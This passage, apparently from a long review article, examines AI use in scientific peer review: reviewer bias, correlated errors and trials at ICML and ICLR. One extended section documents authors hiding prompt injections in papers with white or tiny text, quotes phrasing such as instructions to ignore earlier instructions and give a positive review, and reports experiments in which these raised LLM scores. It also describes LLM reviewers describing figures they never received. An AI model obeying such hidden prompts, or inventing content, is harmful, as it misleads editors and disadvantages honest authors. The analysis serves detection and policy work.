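It is less clear whether knowing the authors changes an AI reviewer's verdict. Human reviewers judged the same finance paper far more favourably under a Nobel laureate's name than under a novice's. In Alharbi's *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), author identity had minimal effect on LLM reviews. But King and Worthington cite warnings in other work about AI reviewers favouring authors for their institution, seniority or fame. The effect may well depend on the model. A venue can avoid most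 of the risk by hiding names from the model.

The LLMs in Alharbi's study had more serious problems than favouritism. They failed to detect errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had never received. When given the figures, they gave slightly higher scores and caught fewer errors.

### Confident writing and AI rewriting

Anonymising a paper doesn't remove its author's writing style. In *Style over Substance?*, Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 anonymised ICLR papers in different styles, with checks that the content stayed similar. Several LLMs then reviewed the versions. The researchers also had each LLM review ten papers ten times to compare the effect of style with the model's normal variation. Guo cites the study as showing that confident phrasing raises LLM review scores.

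This could reward authors who overstate their results. AI reviewers do not seem to make the problem worse by punishing authors for admitting weaknesses. Guo took 21 papers and deleted either their statements of limitations and negative results or an equal amount of background text. The models' percentiles were about one point lower without the limitations, a difference that could be chance, and Opus 5.5 put the same four papers on the accept side either way. With only 21 papers, the test could have missed an effect on individual verdicts, but it makes a large average penalty for disclosing limitations unlikely.

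AI reviewers may also favour text written by AI. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that having an LLM rewrite a paper, which they call "paper laundering", could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

Data from real reviews seem to point the other way. In Pangram's analysis of ICLR 2026, AI reviews gave fully human-written papers one point more, on average, than fully AI-generated ones (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). Both findings can be true, since Baumann and colleagues compared versions of the same paper and Pangram compared different papers. Papers written entirely by AI may just be worse, and an AI reviewer could score them lower while still giving them more credit than they deserve.

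Differences in paper quality can also look like favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs and initially saw what looked like a systematic interaction between AI use in papers and in reviews. But if AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards all weak papers, and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, the reviewers will seem to favour AI-assisted papers even if they treat equally weak human papers the same way.

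Rewriting experiments avoid this confusion because the underlying research stays the same. But an LLM's rewrite may make a paper easier to follow, in which case it would deserve a higher presentation score. Having human experts score both versions would help distinguish improved clarity from a bias toward AI prose.

Guo also found that, among 1,000 randomly drawn ICLR submissions, two GPT models ranked papers first posted online from July 2026 about five percentile points above older ones with the same average human rating. Nobody has explained this gap. The newer papers might contain more AI-written text, or the older ones might include more that other venues had already rejected.

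### Do AI reviewers undervalue new ideas?

Researchers often complain that AI reviewers judge novelty poorly. In the AAAI survey, poor judgement of novelty and significance was part of the most common complaint about the AI reviews, and King and Worthington list failure to recognise or reward novelty among the known concerns about AI reviewing. There is much less direct evidence on this than on leniency.

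Models differ in how often they criticise a paper's novelty. In Guo's main sample, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards did so in 46% to 83% of their reviews, compared with 18% for Opus 4.6 and 0% to 21% for the GPT and Gemini models. We can't tell from these figures which models are right. A model that criticises novelty in most reviews may be dismissing good ideas as old, or it may cover the earlier literature better than the authors do. If a model almost never mentions novelty, the area chair has no assessment of something that matters for acceptance.

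The award winners are perhaps the closest thing to a test, and the two GPT models did badly on them. But award committees have their own tastes and give awards for many reasons, including careful experiments and useful datasets.

A better test would use papers that looked unremarkable at first and later turned out to be important. But identifying them takes years, and by then they are well known and probably in the models' training data. Researchers could avoid this problem by recording a model's verdicts on new papers now and checking them in several years, though the model would probably be out of use by then.

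### Why eight AI reviews are not eight opinions

Venues ask for several reviews partly so that one reviewer's mistake does not decide whether a paper is accepted. This works better when the reviewers make different mistakes.

Suppose that each of *n* reviewers gives a paper its true score plus an error. The errors have variance *s*², and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*. When we add up the errors, the variance of the total has *n* terms of *s*², one for each reviewer, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of reviewers. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

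*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second part. The first part, *rs*², is the error they all share, and it stays the same however many there are. The table shows how much of a single reviewer's error variance is left after averaging.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | Unlimited reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 40% | 21% | 10% |
| 0.35 | 57% | 43% | 35% |
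| 0.8 | 87% | 83% | 80% |

If the correlation between reviewers' errors is 0.1, three reviewers are as good as 2.5 independent ones. If it is 0.8, they are as good as 1.15, so the second and third reviews add almost nothing. Running one model many times has limited value for the same reason. Averaging the runs removes small random differences, but not the mistakes the model makes every time.

Using different models should help, but they resemble each other more than human reviewers do. In the specialists' comparison of criticisms, AI reviewers repeated each other's points far more often than human reviewers did. Baumann and colleagues describe a "hivemind effect" in which AI reviewers agree too much, both on a single paper and across papers. However, the six models' rankings in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* correlated at only 0.15 to 0.66.

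Similar scores do not prove shared error, though, since two perfect reviewers would also agree. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the errors themselves. The researchers had up to eight LLMs from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences, and compared the results with the original human reviews. Individually, the LLMs agreed with human reviewers about as well as other humans did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

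Under the formula, these figures are consistent. Suppose that human reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.1 and that each LLM is as accurate as each human. Eight LLMs would then match 2.4 to 3.0 humans if the LLMs' errors had a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4. That is three to four times the human correlation, within the range that Wei and colleagues report. It is also well below 0.8, so a second model still helps, but further models soon add little. At a correlation of 0.35, even an unlimited number of LLMs would be worth fewer than three independent reviewers.

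When LLMs read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). The researchers also had nine LLMs act as area chairs. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they worked from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they worked from human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including a more varied set of models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none made the judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

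This study counts departures from human judgement as errors, but human judgement is itself unreliable. If all eight LLMs spotted a broken proof that the human reviewers had missed, their low scores would count as a shared error. The true correlation between the models' mistakes could therefore be lower than the study suggests. Researchers could measure it more cleanly by planting flaws in papers and checking whether different models miss the same ones.

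Shared errors could also affect a paper at more than one venue. Authors who were unlucky with their human reviewers can submit the paper elsewhere and get fresh opinions. If the next venue relies on similar models, they are likely to raise the same mistaken objection to a sound paper, and will probably miss the same flaws in a weak one.

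## Do human reviewers judge better with AI help?

At most conferences, a human still takes responsibility for the review and chooses the score, even if an LLM helped. In a large randomized trial at ICML, letting reviewers use LLMs made their reviews slightly longer but hardly changed their scores or the conference's decisions. In another trial, at ICLR, AI feedback made some reviews clearer but had no detectable effect on decisions. Neither trial could show whether the decisions were right, because nobody knows which papers deserved acceptance.

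### The ICML trial

For 2026, ICML had one policy that banned LLMs in peer review and a permissive policy that allowed limited help from them. Kim and colleagues compared the results of the two policies in two ways.

One comparison was between papers under the two policies. Authors had agreed to either policy for 16,877 papers. The organisers picked 1,686 of these at random and moved them to the ban, leaving 15,191 under the permissive policy. All reviewers of a moved paper had to work without an LLM. Papers under the permissive policy could have some reviewers who were allowed to use an LLM and some who were not, which weakened the contrast.

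The other comparison was between reviewers of the same paper. About half of the reviewers had said they would accept either policy. If all the papers assigned to such a reviewer also allowed LLM use, the organisers chose the reviewer's policy at random, which put 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. 940 papers had at least one reviewer from each group.

In the table, the last column shows how much higher the permissive group's figure was when both groups reviewed the same paper.

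| | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy | Difference on the same paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1–6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Average confidence (1–5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Average length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The half-point gap in acceptance could easily be due to chance. With samples of this size, the permissive policy could plausibly have lowered acceptance by up to 2.7 percentage points or raised it by up to 1.7.

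Reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy in the first comparison and somewhat longer in the second. The result for quality is less clear. Area chairs rated reviews from 0 to 6, and Kim and colleagues rescaled the ratings to adjust for generous or strict chairs. Reviews under the permissive policy scored 0.08 standard deviations higher in the comparison of papers and no differently in the comparison of reviewers.

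These two results are compatible. Only 560 papers had quality ratings for both groups of reviewers, so the second comparison was imprecise, and its plausible range of −0.11 to 0.10 includes a true gain of 0.08. But a gain of that size is tiny, and it fell to 0.04 when Kim and colleagues adjusted for the length of the reviews. Since padding alone can raise a review's rating, some or all of the gain may not be a real improvement.

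### A policy is not the same as its use

The trial measured the effect of a conference's LLM policy, which organisers need to know when they set one. It provides weaker evidence about the effect of using an LLM to review, because many reviewers used one despite the ban and some who were allowed to use one did not.

The AI-text detector Pangram classed 58.8% of the reviews of moved papers as human-written, compared with 37.0% for papers under the permissive policy. By this rough measure, the policy changed about 22 reviews in every 100, or slightly less than one per paper. If LLM use raised a reviewer's score by a full point, the two groups' average scores would have differed by only 0.22 points.

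The permissive group's average score was 0.01 higher, with a plausible range from 0.02 lower to 0.05 higher. Dividing this range by 0.22 suggests that using an LLM changed a reviewer's score by between −0.1 and +0.2 points on average. This assumes that Pangram measured the change in behaviour correctly and that the policy affected scores only through LLM use. The trial therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

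The estimate also applies only to reviewers whose behaviour depended on the rule. These people obey a ban, and they are probably fairly careful with an LLM when they are allowed to use it. The trial is least able to measure the most worrying kind of use, because someone who would have had an LLM write the entire review under either policy adds nothing to the difference between the groups.

### Do reviewers who use AI give higher scores?

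*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of ICLR 2024, found larger effects. It ran the detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews and compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers. The AI-assisted reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time. The gap was widest, at 0.45 points, for papers that had received the lowest possible score from another human reviewer.

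To see whether this affected decisions, the researchers took each paper with exactly one AI-assisted review and looked for a paper with only human reviews. The two papers had to have the same number of reviews, and all but one of their scores had to match. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted 8 might be paired with one that had human scores of 5, 6 and 7. From the possible matches, they chose the paper with the most similar abstract and reviews.

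Across about 2,580 pairs, the papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. The difference was 4.9 points for borderline papers, whose matching scores averaged between 5 and 6. In that group, 73.6% of the papers with only human reviews were accepted.

Sharma and colleagues also found AI-assisted reviews more lenient, using a different detection method. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, these reviews rated papers with little sign of LLM use 0.25 points higher than human reviews did.

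Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the possibility that AI-assisted reviewers got better papers, but the reviewers themselves may still differ. People who use an LLM may be more lenient to begin with, or less sure of the subject and therefore reluctant to give a harsh score. A favourable opinion could also lead to LLM use, since a reviewer who likes a paper and has little to criticise may use an LLM to fill out the form. Randomization addresses all of these explanations because it puts similar numbers of lenient, unsure and hurried reviewers in both groups.

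Russo Latona and colleagues calculated that a very small hidden bias could undermine their result for borderline papers. If some unmeasured difference made one paper in each pair 52% likely to be the one with the AI-assisted review, instead of 50%, the result could lose its statistical significance. Borderline papers were also one of seven groups the researchers tested, which makes a chance finding more likely, although this is the group where one would most expect a single score to matter.

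The ICML trial doesn't rule out the 0.14-point effect on scores, which falls within the range calculated above, though the two conferences used different scales. The effect on acceptance is harder to reconcile with the trial. If each additional AI-assisted review raised a paper's chances by 3.1 points, the permissive policy should have raised ICML's acceptance rate by about 2.6 points. The rate was instead 0.5 points lower under that policy, and a true increase of more than 1.7 points would be surprising. Both estimates are uncertain enough that chance could explain much of the gap.

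There may also be real differences between the two situations. GPTZero mostly detects reviews in which an LLM wrote much of the text, while ICML's policy permitted only lighter uses. LLMs also changed between 2024 and 2026. Some recent models are far harsher than their predecessors, so a reviewer who borrows opinions from an LLM today might give lower scores than one who did so in 2024.

### Clearer reviews or better decisions?

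The AI system that commented on reviews at ICLR in 2025 offered more limited help. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the system and describe it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, two LLMs drafted suggestions, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones and a fifth formatted the rest. Automatic checks then blocked any feedback that was badly formatted or merely restated the review.

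The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for AI feedback. They selected 22,467 reviews for it, of which 18,946 received suggestions. Most of the others didn't need any. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The feedback therefore prompted roughly 17 reviewers in 100 to revise a review they would otherwise have left unchanged.

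Two AI researchers then compared 100 reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample included only reviews by people who had received three or four suggestions and adopted more than 60% of them, so this figure describes the reviewers who used the feedback most. The revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, which may have made them look better.

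Some of the extra words were clearly useful. One reviewer complained that three theorems relied on a strong assumption. After the AI asked why this was a problem, the reviewer cited two earlier papers that did not need the assumption, which gave the authors something specific to answer. Other revisions helped less. When a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, the AI pointed to a table that already contained results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

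The feedback also led authors to write 6% longer rebuttals and reviewers to write 5.5% longer replies. But 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback were accepted, compared with 30.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A large improvement in decisions would have been surprising, because the researchers designed the system to sharpen points the reviewer had already made, not to add new ones. It rarely corrected misunderstandings, since it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. If a reviewer had overlooked a broken proof, the AI would have helped them write more clearly but would not have pointed out the flaw.

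Acceptance rates are also a poor measure of whether decisions improved. If AI help led a conference to reject 100 flawed papers that it would have accepted, and to accept 100 sound ones in their place, its decisions would be better but its acceptance rate would be the same. Average scores might not change either. The near-zero differences at ICML are therefore compatible with better decisions, worse decisions or no change. To tell these apart, researchers could plant flaws in papers and compare how often reviewers with and without AI help find them.

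For its 2026 conference, NeurIPS designed an experiment that fills part of this gap. For each paper, it randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work alone, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. The LLM runs inside the reviewing site, which records every exchange, so the researchers can see what reviewers asked for and what they did with the answers. However, reviewers in the unassisted group could still use another chatbot. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing how reviewers produced them, but they could still mistake a long review for a good one.

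### Do reviewers anchor on the AI's opinion?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first opinion or number a person sees. A reviewer who starts with an AI's list of weaknesses may spend the available time checking that list and never look for other problems. A reviewer who over-relies on the AI goes further and accepts its points without checking them properly.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers who use LLMs do not simply copy the LLM's output. Sharma and colleagues had LLMs write complete reviews and found that the scores barely separated strong papers from weak ones. Human reviewers who used LLMs were much less lenient towards weak papers than the LLMs were on their own. The study also found that, given the same reviewer scores, area chairs who used an LLM for their meta-reviews recommended acceptance more often than chairs who did not, while LLMs working alone were harsher.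 If the chairs had left the decision to the LLM, they should have become harsher too.

Reviewers' own accounts are also mostly reassuring, but they are weak evidence because people can be influenced without noticing it. At AAAI, only 14% of reviewers and area chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 84% of reviewers who used an LLM said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. Yet about 17% did not say they stood behind all the substantive claims in their own reviews.

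In the survey, 76% of reviewers who used an LLM said it had improved their reviews, and 57% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations. In the trial, however, the permissive policy raised quality ratings very little, if at all, and left average confidence unchanged. This doesn't prove the reviewers wrong, because the policy changed only a fraction of the reviews. But Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reviewers' stated confidence and expertise did not correlate with objective measures of their reviews' quality.

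Anchoring would probably distort judgments of importance the most. A reviewer can check an AI's claim that two numbers in a paper don't match, but has few ways to check its verdict on the paper's importance. AI is also weaker at such verdicts. James Zou, one of the researchers behind the ICLR feedback trial, says in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that some of them border on sycophancy.

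None of these studies tested anchoring directly. Researchers could do so by showing an AI report that contains a false criticism to some reviewers before they write their reviews and to others afterwards, then counting how many in each group repeat the mistake.

### How help for each reviewer can hurt the panel

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* points out that a conference's decisions can get worse even if an AI makes every reviewer more accurate, because reviewers share the AI's mistakes, whereas their own biases differ from person to person.

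A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose that each reviewer's score has an error with variance *s*², that the AI's error has the same variance, and that all these errors are independent. Each of *n* reviewers reads the same AI report and gives it a weight of *w*, and their own opinion a weight of 1 − *w*. The error in their average score then has a variance of

*s*²((1 − *w*)²/*n* + *w*²)

As before, adding reviewers reduces only the first part, their own errors. The AI's error remains because it has influenced all of their judgments. The table shows the result if reviewers give the AI half the weight.

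| Who decides | Error variance left |
| --- | --- |
| One reviewer alone | 100% |
| One reviewer, influenced by the AI | 50% |
| Four reviewers alone | 25% |
| Four reviewers, all influenced by the same AI | 31% |
| Four reviewers alone, plus the AI as a fifth opinion | 20% |

The AI halves each reviewer's error variance, so all four could truthfully report that it had helped them. But it makes their average less accurate. The area chair may not notice, because when four reviews agree, the reviewers seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

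The result depends on how accurate the AI is. If its error variance were half that of a human reviewer, the average score of the four influenced reviewers would have 19% of a single reviewer's error variance. That is better than the 25% they would have without the AI, and almost as good as the 18% from adding the AI as a separate opinion. Anchoring is therefore much less of a problem when the AI is very accurate at the kind of judgement being made.

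### Will reviewers lose the skill?

Reviewers who always start from an AI's criticisms may gradually become worse at finding problems themselves, and so worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The risk seems greatest for new researchers, who learn to judge papers partly by reviewing them. In the ICML survey, 37% of respondents were PhD students, and some respondents said that goals of reviewing included learning about a subfield or learning to write better reviews.

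There is no direct evidence yet of such a loss in peer review. Kim and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of work, some of which found that AI assistance reduced people's opportunities to develop expertise and critical thinking, while others found that it could support learning. A trial at one conference can't settle this, because skills probably fade over years. Researchers would need to follow reviewers over several conferences and occasionally test them without an LLM.

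### Human review first, AI report second

AAAI's new order reduces anchoring by showing reviewers the AI report only after they have filed their own, as journals usually do with other reviewers' reports. In the model above, this moves the panel from the fourth row of the table towards the fifth. The Alignment journal also plans to use this order, but acknowledges that reviewers may waste time if the AI report raises a problem they would have wanted to address from the start.

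The ICLR system also provided feedback only after reviewers had submitted their reviews, and it barely affected their scores. Before the rebuttal period, 8.1% of reviewers in the feedback group changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% in the control group. The feedback didn't evaluate the paper, though, so a full AI review might have more influence.

This order also gives the venue a record of what each reviewer thought before seeing the AI report. Comparing that record with the final reviews shows how often reviewers changed their minds. If some papers contain planted flaws, the venue can also see whether the changes were corrections or new mistakes.

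The Alignment journal expects reviewers to use their own LLMs and considers a ban infeasible and probably undesirable. Delaying the journal's own report therefore prevents reviewers from anchoring on that report, but not on what another chatbot has already told them about the paper.

Reviewers may also anchor on their own first verdict. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 75% to 81% of reviews stayed the same after the authors' rebuttal. Some of those reviewers will have had good reasons, but a reviewer who has already committed to a score may also ignore a real error that the AI found. The area chair therefore needs to read the AI report too, rather than rely on reviewers to pass on its correct findings.

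## Which papers have carried concealed prompts for AI reviewers?

An author who suspects that a reviewer will give the paper to an LLM can hide instructions for the LLM in the paper. In 2025, journalists and researchers found hidden instructions in more than 20 preprints, mostly in computer science, and nearly all of them asked for praise. In November 2026, a publisher retracted a journal article because it contained one. Nobody has shown that any of these instructions got a paper accepted, but the searches mostly catch authors who forgot to remove them.

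### How text that nobody sees reaches an LLM

A *prompt injection* is text placed in material that an LLM will read, intended to make the LLM follow it as an instruction. A *concealed prompt* is a prompt injection that an author hides in a paper to get a better AI review.

Hidden prompts work because a person sees the page as the screen displays it, while an LLM usually receives the characters stored in the file, where white letters on a white page look the same as black ones. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, lists many other ways to hide text, such as shrinking it to almost nothing, covering it with an image, placing it outside the visible page, or using a font in which every letter is blank. Some of these methods also hide the text from ordinary text-extraction programs, but Murray found that ChatGPT could still read it.

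When a reviewer uploads a paper containing a concealed prompt and asks for a review, the LLM receives two requests, one from the reviewer and one from the author, placed among thousands of words of the paper. It has to work out from context which is which. Lin (2025) explains in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* that LLMs do not reliably separate a document from the instructions they are given.

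People hid text for AI systems in other places before they hid it in research papers. In March 2023 the computer scientist Mark Riedl put white text on his own web page and showed that it could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information about him. Job applicants soon put white text in their CVs to get past automated screening. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*, the idea may have spread to research papers in November 2024, when Jonathan Lorraine, a scientist at the chip company Nvidia, suggested on social media that authors who got harsh reviews from LLMs hide "some extra guidance" in their papers.

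### The preprints of July 2025

Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) made hidden prompts in papers widely known. Its reporters found prompts concealed in white or tiny text in 17 English-language preprints on arXiv. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University and the University of Washington.

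Ten days later *Nature* reported 18 such preprints from 44 institutions in 11 countries. *Nature* counted more institutions than Nikkei did, probably because Nikkei included only those of the lead authors.

Lin also found 18 preprints and published the full text of their prompts.

| What the prompt told the LLM to do | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Give a positive review | 10 |
| Recommend acceptance, citing rigour and novelty | 3 |
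| Both of these | 2 |
| Follow a detailed outline for a favourable review | 3 |

The 18 papers contained only six different prompts, and seven papers used the same one. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied the prompts from each other. The dates are consistent with the prompts originating in late 2024. Going by the identifiers on Lin's list, 11 papers, all posted between January and June 2025, had the prompt in their first version. Lin found it in a later revision of the other seven.

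These authors had probably forgotten to remove the prompts. Conferences receive a PDF, but arXiv encourages authors to upload the source files too, lets anyone download them and keeps every old version. A command that turns text white is easy to spot in a source file. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, notes that some authors had deleted the prompts from later versions, but the earlier ones stayed online.

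### How authors and conferences responded

heise online's *Give only positive reviews* reports that one co-author called the concealed prompt inappropriate and said the paper would be withdrawn, while another defended the practice. One university promised new guidelines on AI. Several authors withdrew their papers from conferences or asked arXiv to take them down.

ICML learned of concealed prompts after it had made its decisions for 2025. It searched the submissions and found a handful of them among the accepted papers. Under ICML's *Publication Ethics*, updated on 11 July 2025, such prompts are scientific misconduct if they are meant to obtain a favourable review. The organisers still kept the papers in the conference, because it was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's board and oversight committee.

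Another conference was stricter and desk-rejected a submission for "scientific misconduct" because it contained a concealed prompt. The APA post quotes the anonymous author, who had added the prompt without consulting the co-authors. The conference's policies had not explicitly prohibited concealed prompts. Explicit rules have since become more common. By September 2026, guidelines in South Korea banned such prompts, according to *Weekend reads* (2026), a weekly digest from Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions.

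### Did later searches find more?

At first the practice seemed confined to one preprint server. In July 2025 Lin ran the same searches on four others (SSRN, PsyArXiv, bioRxiv and medRxiv) and found no concealed prompts. A search of Google Scholar found none in published, peer-reviewed papers.

Murray searched more widely in August and found more preprints with hidden prompts. One seemed to be under review at ACL Rolling Review at the time, and Murray alerted the editors there. The resulting collection included 22 preprints as PDFs and 20 as web pages. Some papers may appear in both formats, so the collection has at least 22 different preprints, five more than the 17 papers from Lin's list that were still online.

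Murray also built a tool to detect hidden prompts. It searches the file's text for suspicious phrases, takes a picture of that part of the page, and checks whether the words are visible in it. The tool flagged three of the 3,257 papers in ICML's 2025 proceedings, and all three were false alarms.

The tool found no sign of the prompts in the published proceedings, although ICML had found a handful in accepted papers only weeks earlier. The authors had presumably deleted them from the final versions, but the tool could also have missed some. It did find the prompts in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, but Murray had found most of those documents by searching for the same sort of stock phrases that the tool looks for.

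### Two cases from November 2026

In Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), Nick Brown, a researcher known for finding problems in published papers, describes an SSRN preprint with a prompt hidden in one of its figures. The text was tiny and the same colour as the graph behind it. It asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review", which is more cautious than the prompts of 2025 and would make the resulting review look less suspicious. Brown found the preprint by searching Google Scholar for typical prompts, then located the text by searching the PDF for "Ignore". The later journal version does not contain the text box.

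In the other case, the prompt did reach a journal. In October 2026, *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, a Taylor & Francis journal, published an article by five researchers at Northeast Forestry University in China. The article contained instructions to ignore earlier instructions, write a positive review immediately and avoid mentioning anything negative. Zeynep Arsel, a marketing professor at Concordia University in Montreal, pointed out the instructions on LinkedIn. *More AI Prompts Found in Journal Papers* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither the lead author nor the university answered questions from the press.

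Taylor & Francis investigated and retracted the article. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed adding the prompt to a revised version of the manuscript. They had put it in white one-point type in the data-availability statement, which few people read closely. If the journal's typesetters copied the text into their own layout, the white lettering would have become ordinary print, which may be how a reader noticed it. Arsel blames reviewers who do not read the papers, and publishers who leave steps such as final copyediting to machines.

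Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that the publisher gave a breach of its editorial policies as its reason, so the retraction doesn't mean that anyone found an error in the research. The prompt was in a revised version of the paper. Journals normally ask for a revision after a first round of reviews, so the paper had probably passed that round without the prompt, which could only have influenced what happened afterwards.

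### Is a concealed prompt only a trap?

Some authors say that their prompts only affect reviewers who break the rules. A Waseda professor who co-wrote one of the 2025 preprints said the prompt was meant to counter "lazy reviewers" who use AI. The author in the APA post compared hiding a prompt to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who has been stealing it, since neither does anything if everyone follows the rules.

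The grievance behind this is understandable, since this author had received a review that recommended rejection and looked entirely LLM-written. The other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance, but the one who recommended rejection didn't respond to follow-ups, the editors didn't assign another reviewer, and the paper was rejected. The biologist Timothée Poisot once received a review that still contained a chatbot's line introducing "a revised version of your review".

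ICML responds by comparing the concealed prompt to a bribe. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct, even though the reviewer is not supposed to accept it. The comparison is a good reply to the claim that the reviewer's wrongdoing excuses the author's, but ICML takes for granted that the prompt is more like a bribe than a trap.

The wording of the prompts is better evidence of whether they were meant to catch reviewers using AI. Lin argues that a real trap would expose AI use without helping the author, for example by telling the LLM to review a different paper. All 18 prompts on Lin's list asked for praise or acceptance instead.

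A prompt that asks for praise is also useless as a trap for reviewers who use LLMs, because nobody can tell when it has worked. A glowing review might come from an LLM or from a reviewer who loved the paper, and an author who receives one has little reason to complain. The three longest prompts would even have helped the reviewer avoid detection, because they told the LLM to add a few trivial weaknesses, such as the formatting of the figures, so that the review would look normal. A request for praise does the reviewer no harm, and it gives the author an advantage over others competing for the same places.

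The APA post's author conceded that a neutral prompt would have been safer, but thought it might not work, because a reviewer who gets a risotto recipe instead of a review will notice and find a way around it. But a neutral prompt can be less obvious than a recipe. One preprint that Murray found told the LLM to include the phrase "methodically considered" and to change nothing else in the review. If the phrase appears, the author has some evidence to show the editors and has gained no unfair advantage. ICML accepts prompts of this kind, and in 2026 its own organisers hid similar markers in papers, as *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes.

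The defence also assumes that a reviewer who uses an LLM is breaking the rules. That was true at ICML in 2025, but the publisher Springer Nature allows some use, and AAAI now produces its own AI reviews. At such venues, a concealed prompt would interfere with a permitted tool.

The self-defence argument fails for nearly all the known prompts, though this does not prove that every author meant to cheat. Some seem to have copied a popular trick without much thought, at a time when few venues had a rule against it. In the first version of the paper, Lin called the practice misconduct and inferred an intent to manipulate from the wording. In the version published in 2026, Lin called it a "questionable research practice", a lesser charge that leaves intent open. Lin also pointed out in the first version that authors can accept a good review if the prompt works and call it a test if someone finds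 it. That explanation would be much easier to believe if the author had told the editors about the test in advance.

### What the known cases leave open

The known cases are weak evidence of how common concealed prompts are. Most searches looked for stock phrases in public files, so they would miss prompts with unusual wording and prompts that authors removed before posting the paper. Prompts are most useful in conference submissions, which are often confidential. ICML's search came closest to a proper count, finding "a handful" among the papers it accepted in 2025. If that means about five, roughly one in 650 had a prompt, but ICML described its investigation as preliminary.

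Counts of hidden prompts can also be too high because venues now insert their own. A NeurIPS reviewer at first rejected a paper over a hidden prompt that the organisers had inserted, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*.

It is also unknown whether any concealed prompt changed a decision. To do so, a reviewer must give the paper to an LLM, the LLM must follow the prompt, the reviewer must keep the resulting verdict, and the verdict must influence the area chair or editor. The first step is plausible even at venues that ban LLMs, since some reviewers use them anyway. The second is less certain, because hidden prompts made no difference when Lin explicitly asked an LLM for critical comments, but they have had large effects in experiments with other requests.

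ICML accepted some papers with concealed prompts, but this doesn't show that the prompts worked. It might have accepted those papers anyway, and it did not say how many rejected papers had prompts. It is also unclear from the biomechanics authors' admission whether any reviewer gave their manuscript to an LLM. A conference has every submitted file and review, so it could check whether reviewers who seem to have used an LLM gave papers with concealed prompts higher scores than the other reviewers of the same papers did.

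## How easily can authors manipulate AI reviewers?

In experiments, authors could raise an AI reviewer's scores with hidden instructions, a reworded abstract or invented results. Hidden instructions had the largest effects, but some recent models mostly ignore the best-known of them, and a venue can remove many before an LLM reads the paper. Rewording the abstract has a smaller effect and is much harder to stop. None of these experiments tested whether an inflated AI review changes a human decision.

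### Asking for a good review

In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) tested hidden prompts on 1,000 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2024. Ten LLMs reviewed the papers with no added text, with a short request for high scores, and with a short request for low scores. The table shows the share of ratings that were "borderline accept" or better for six of the models. The share for human reviewers was 43%.

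| Model | No request | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
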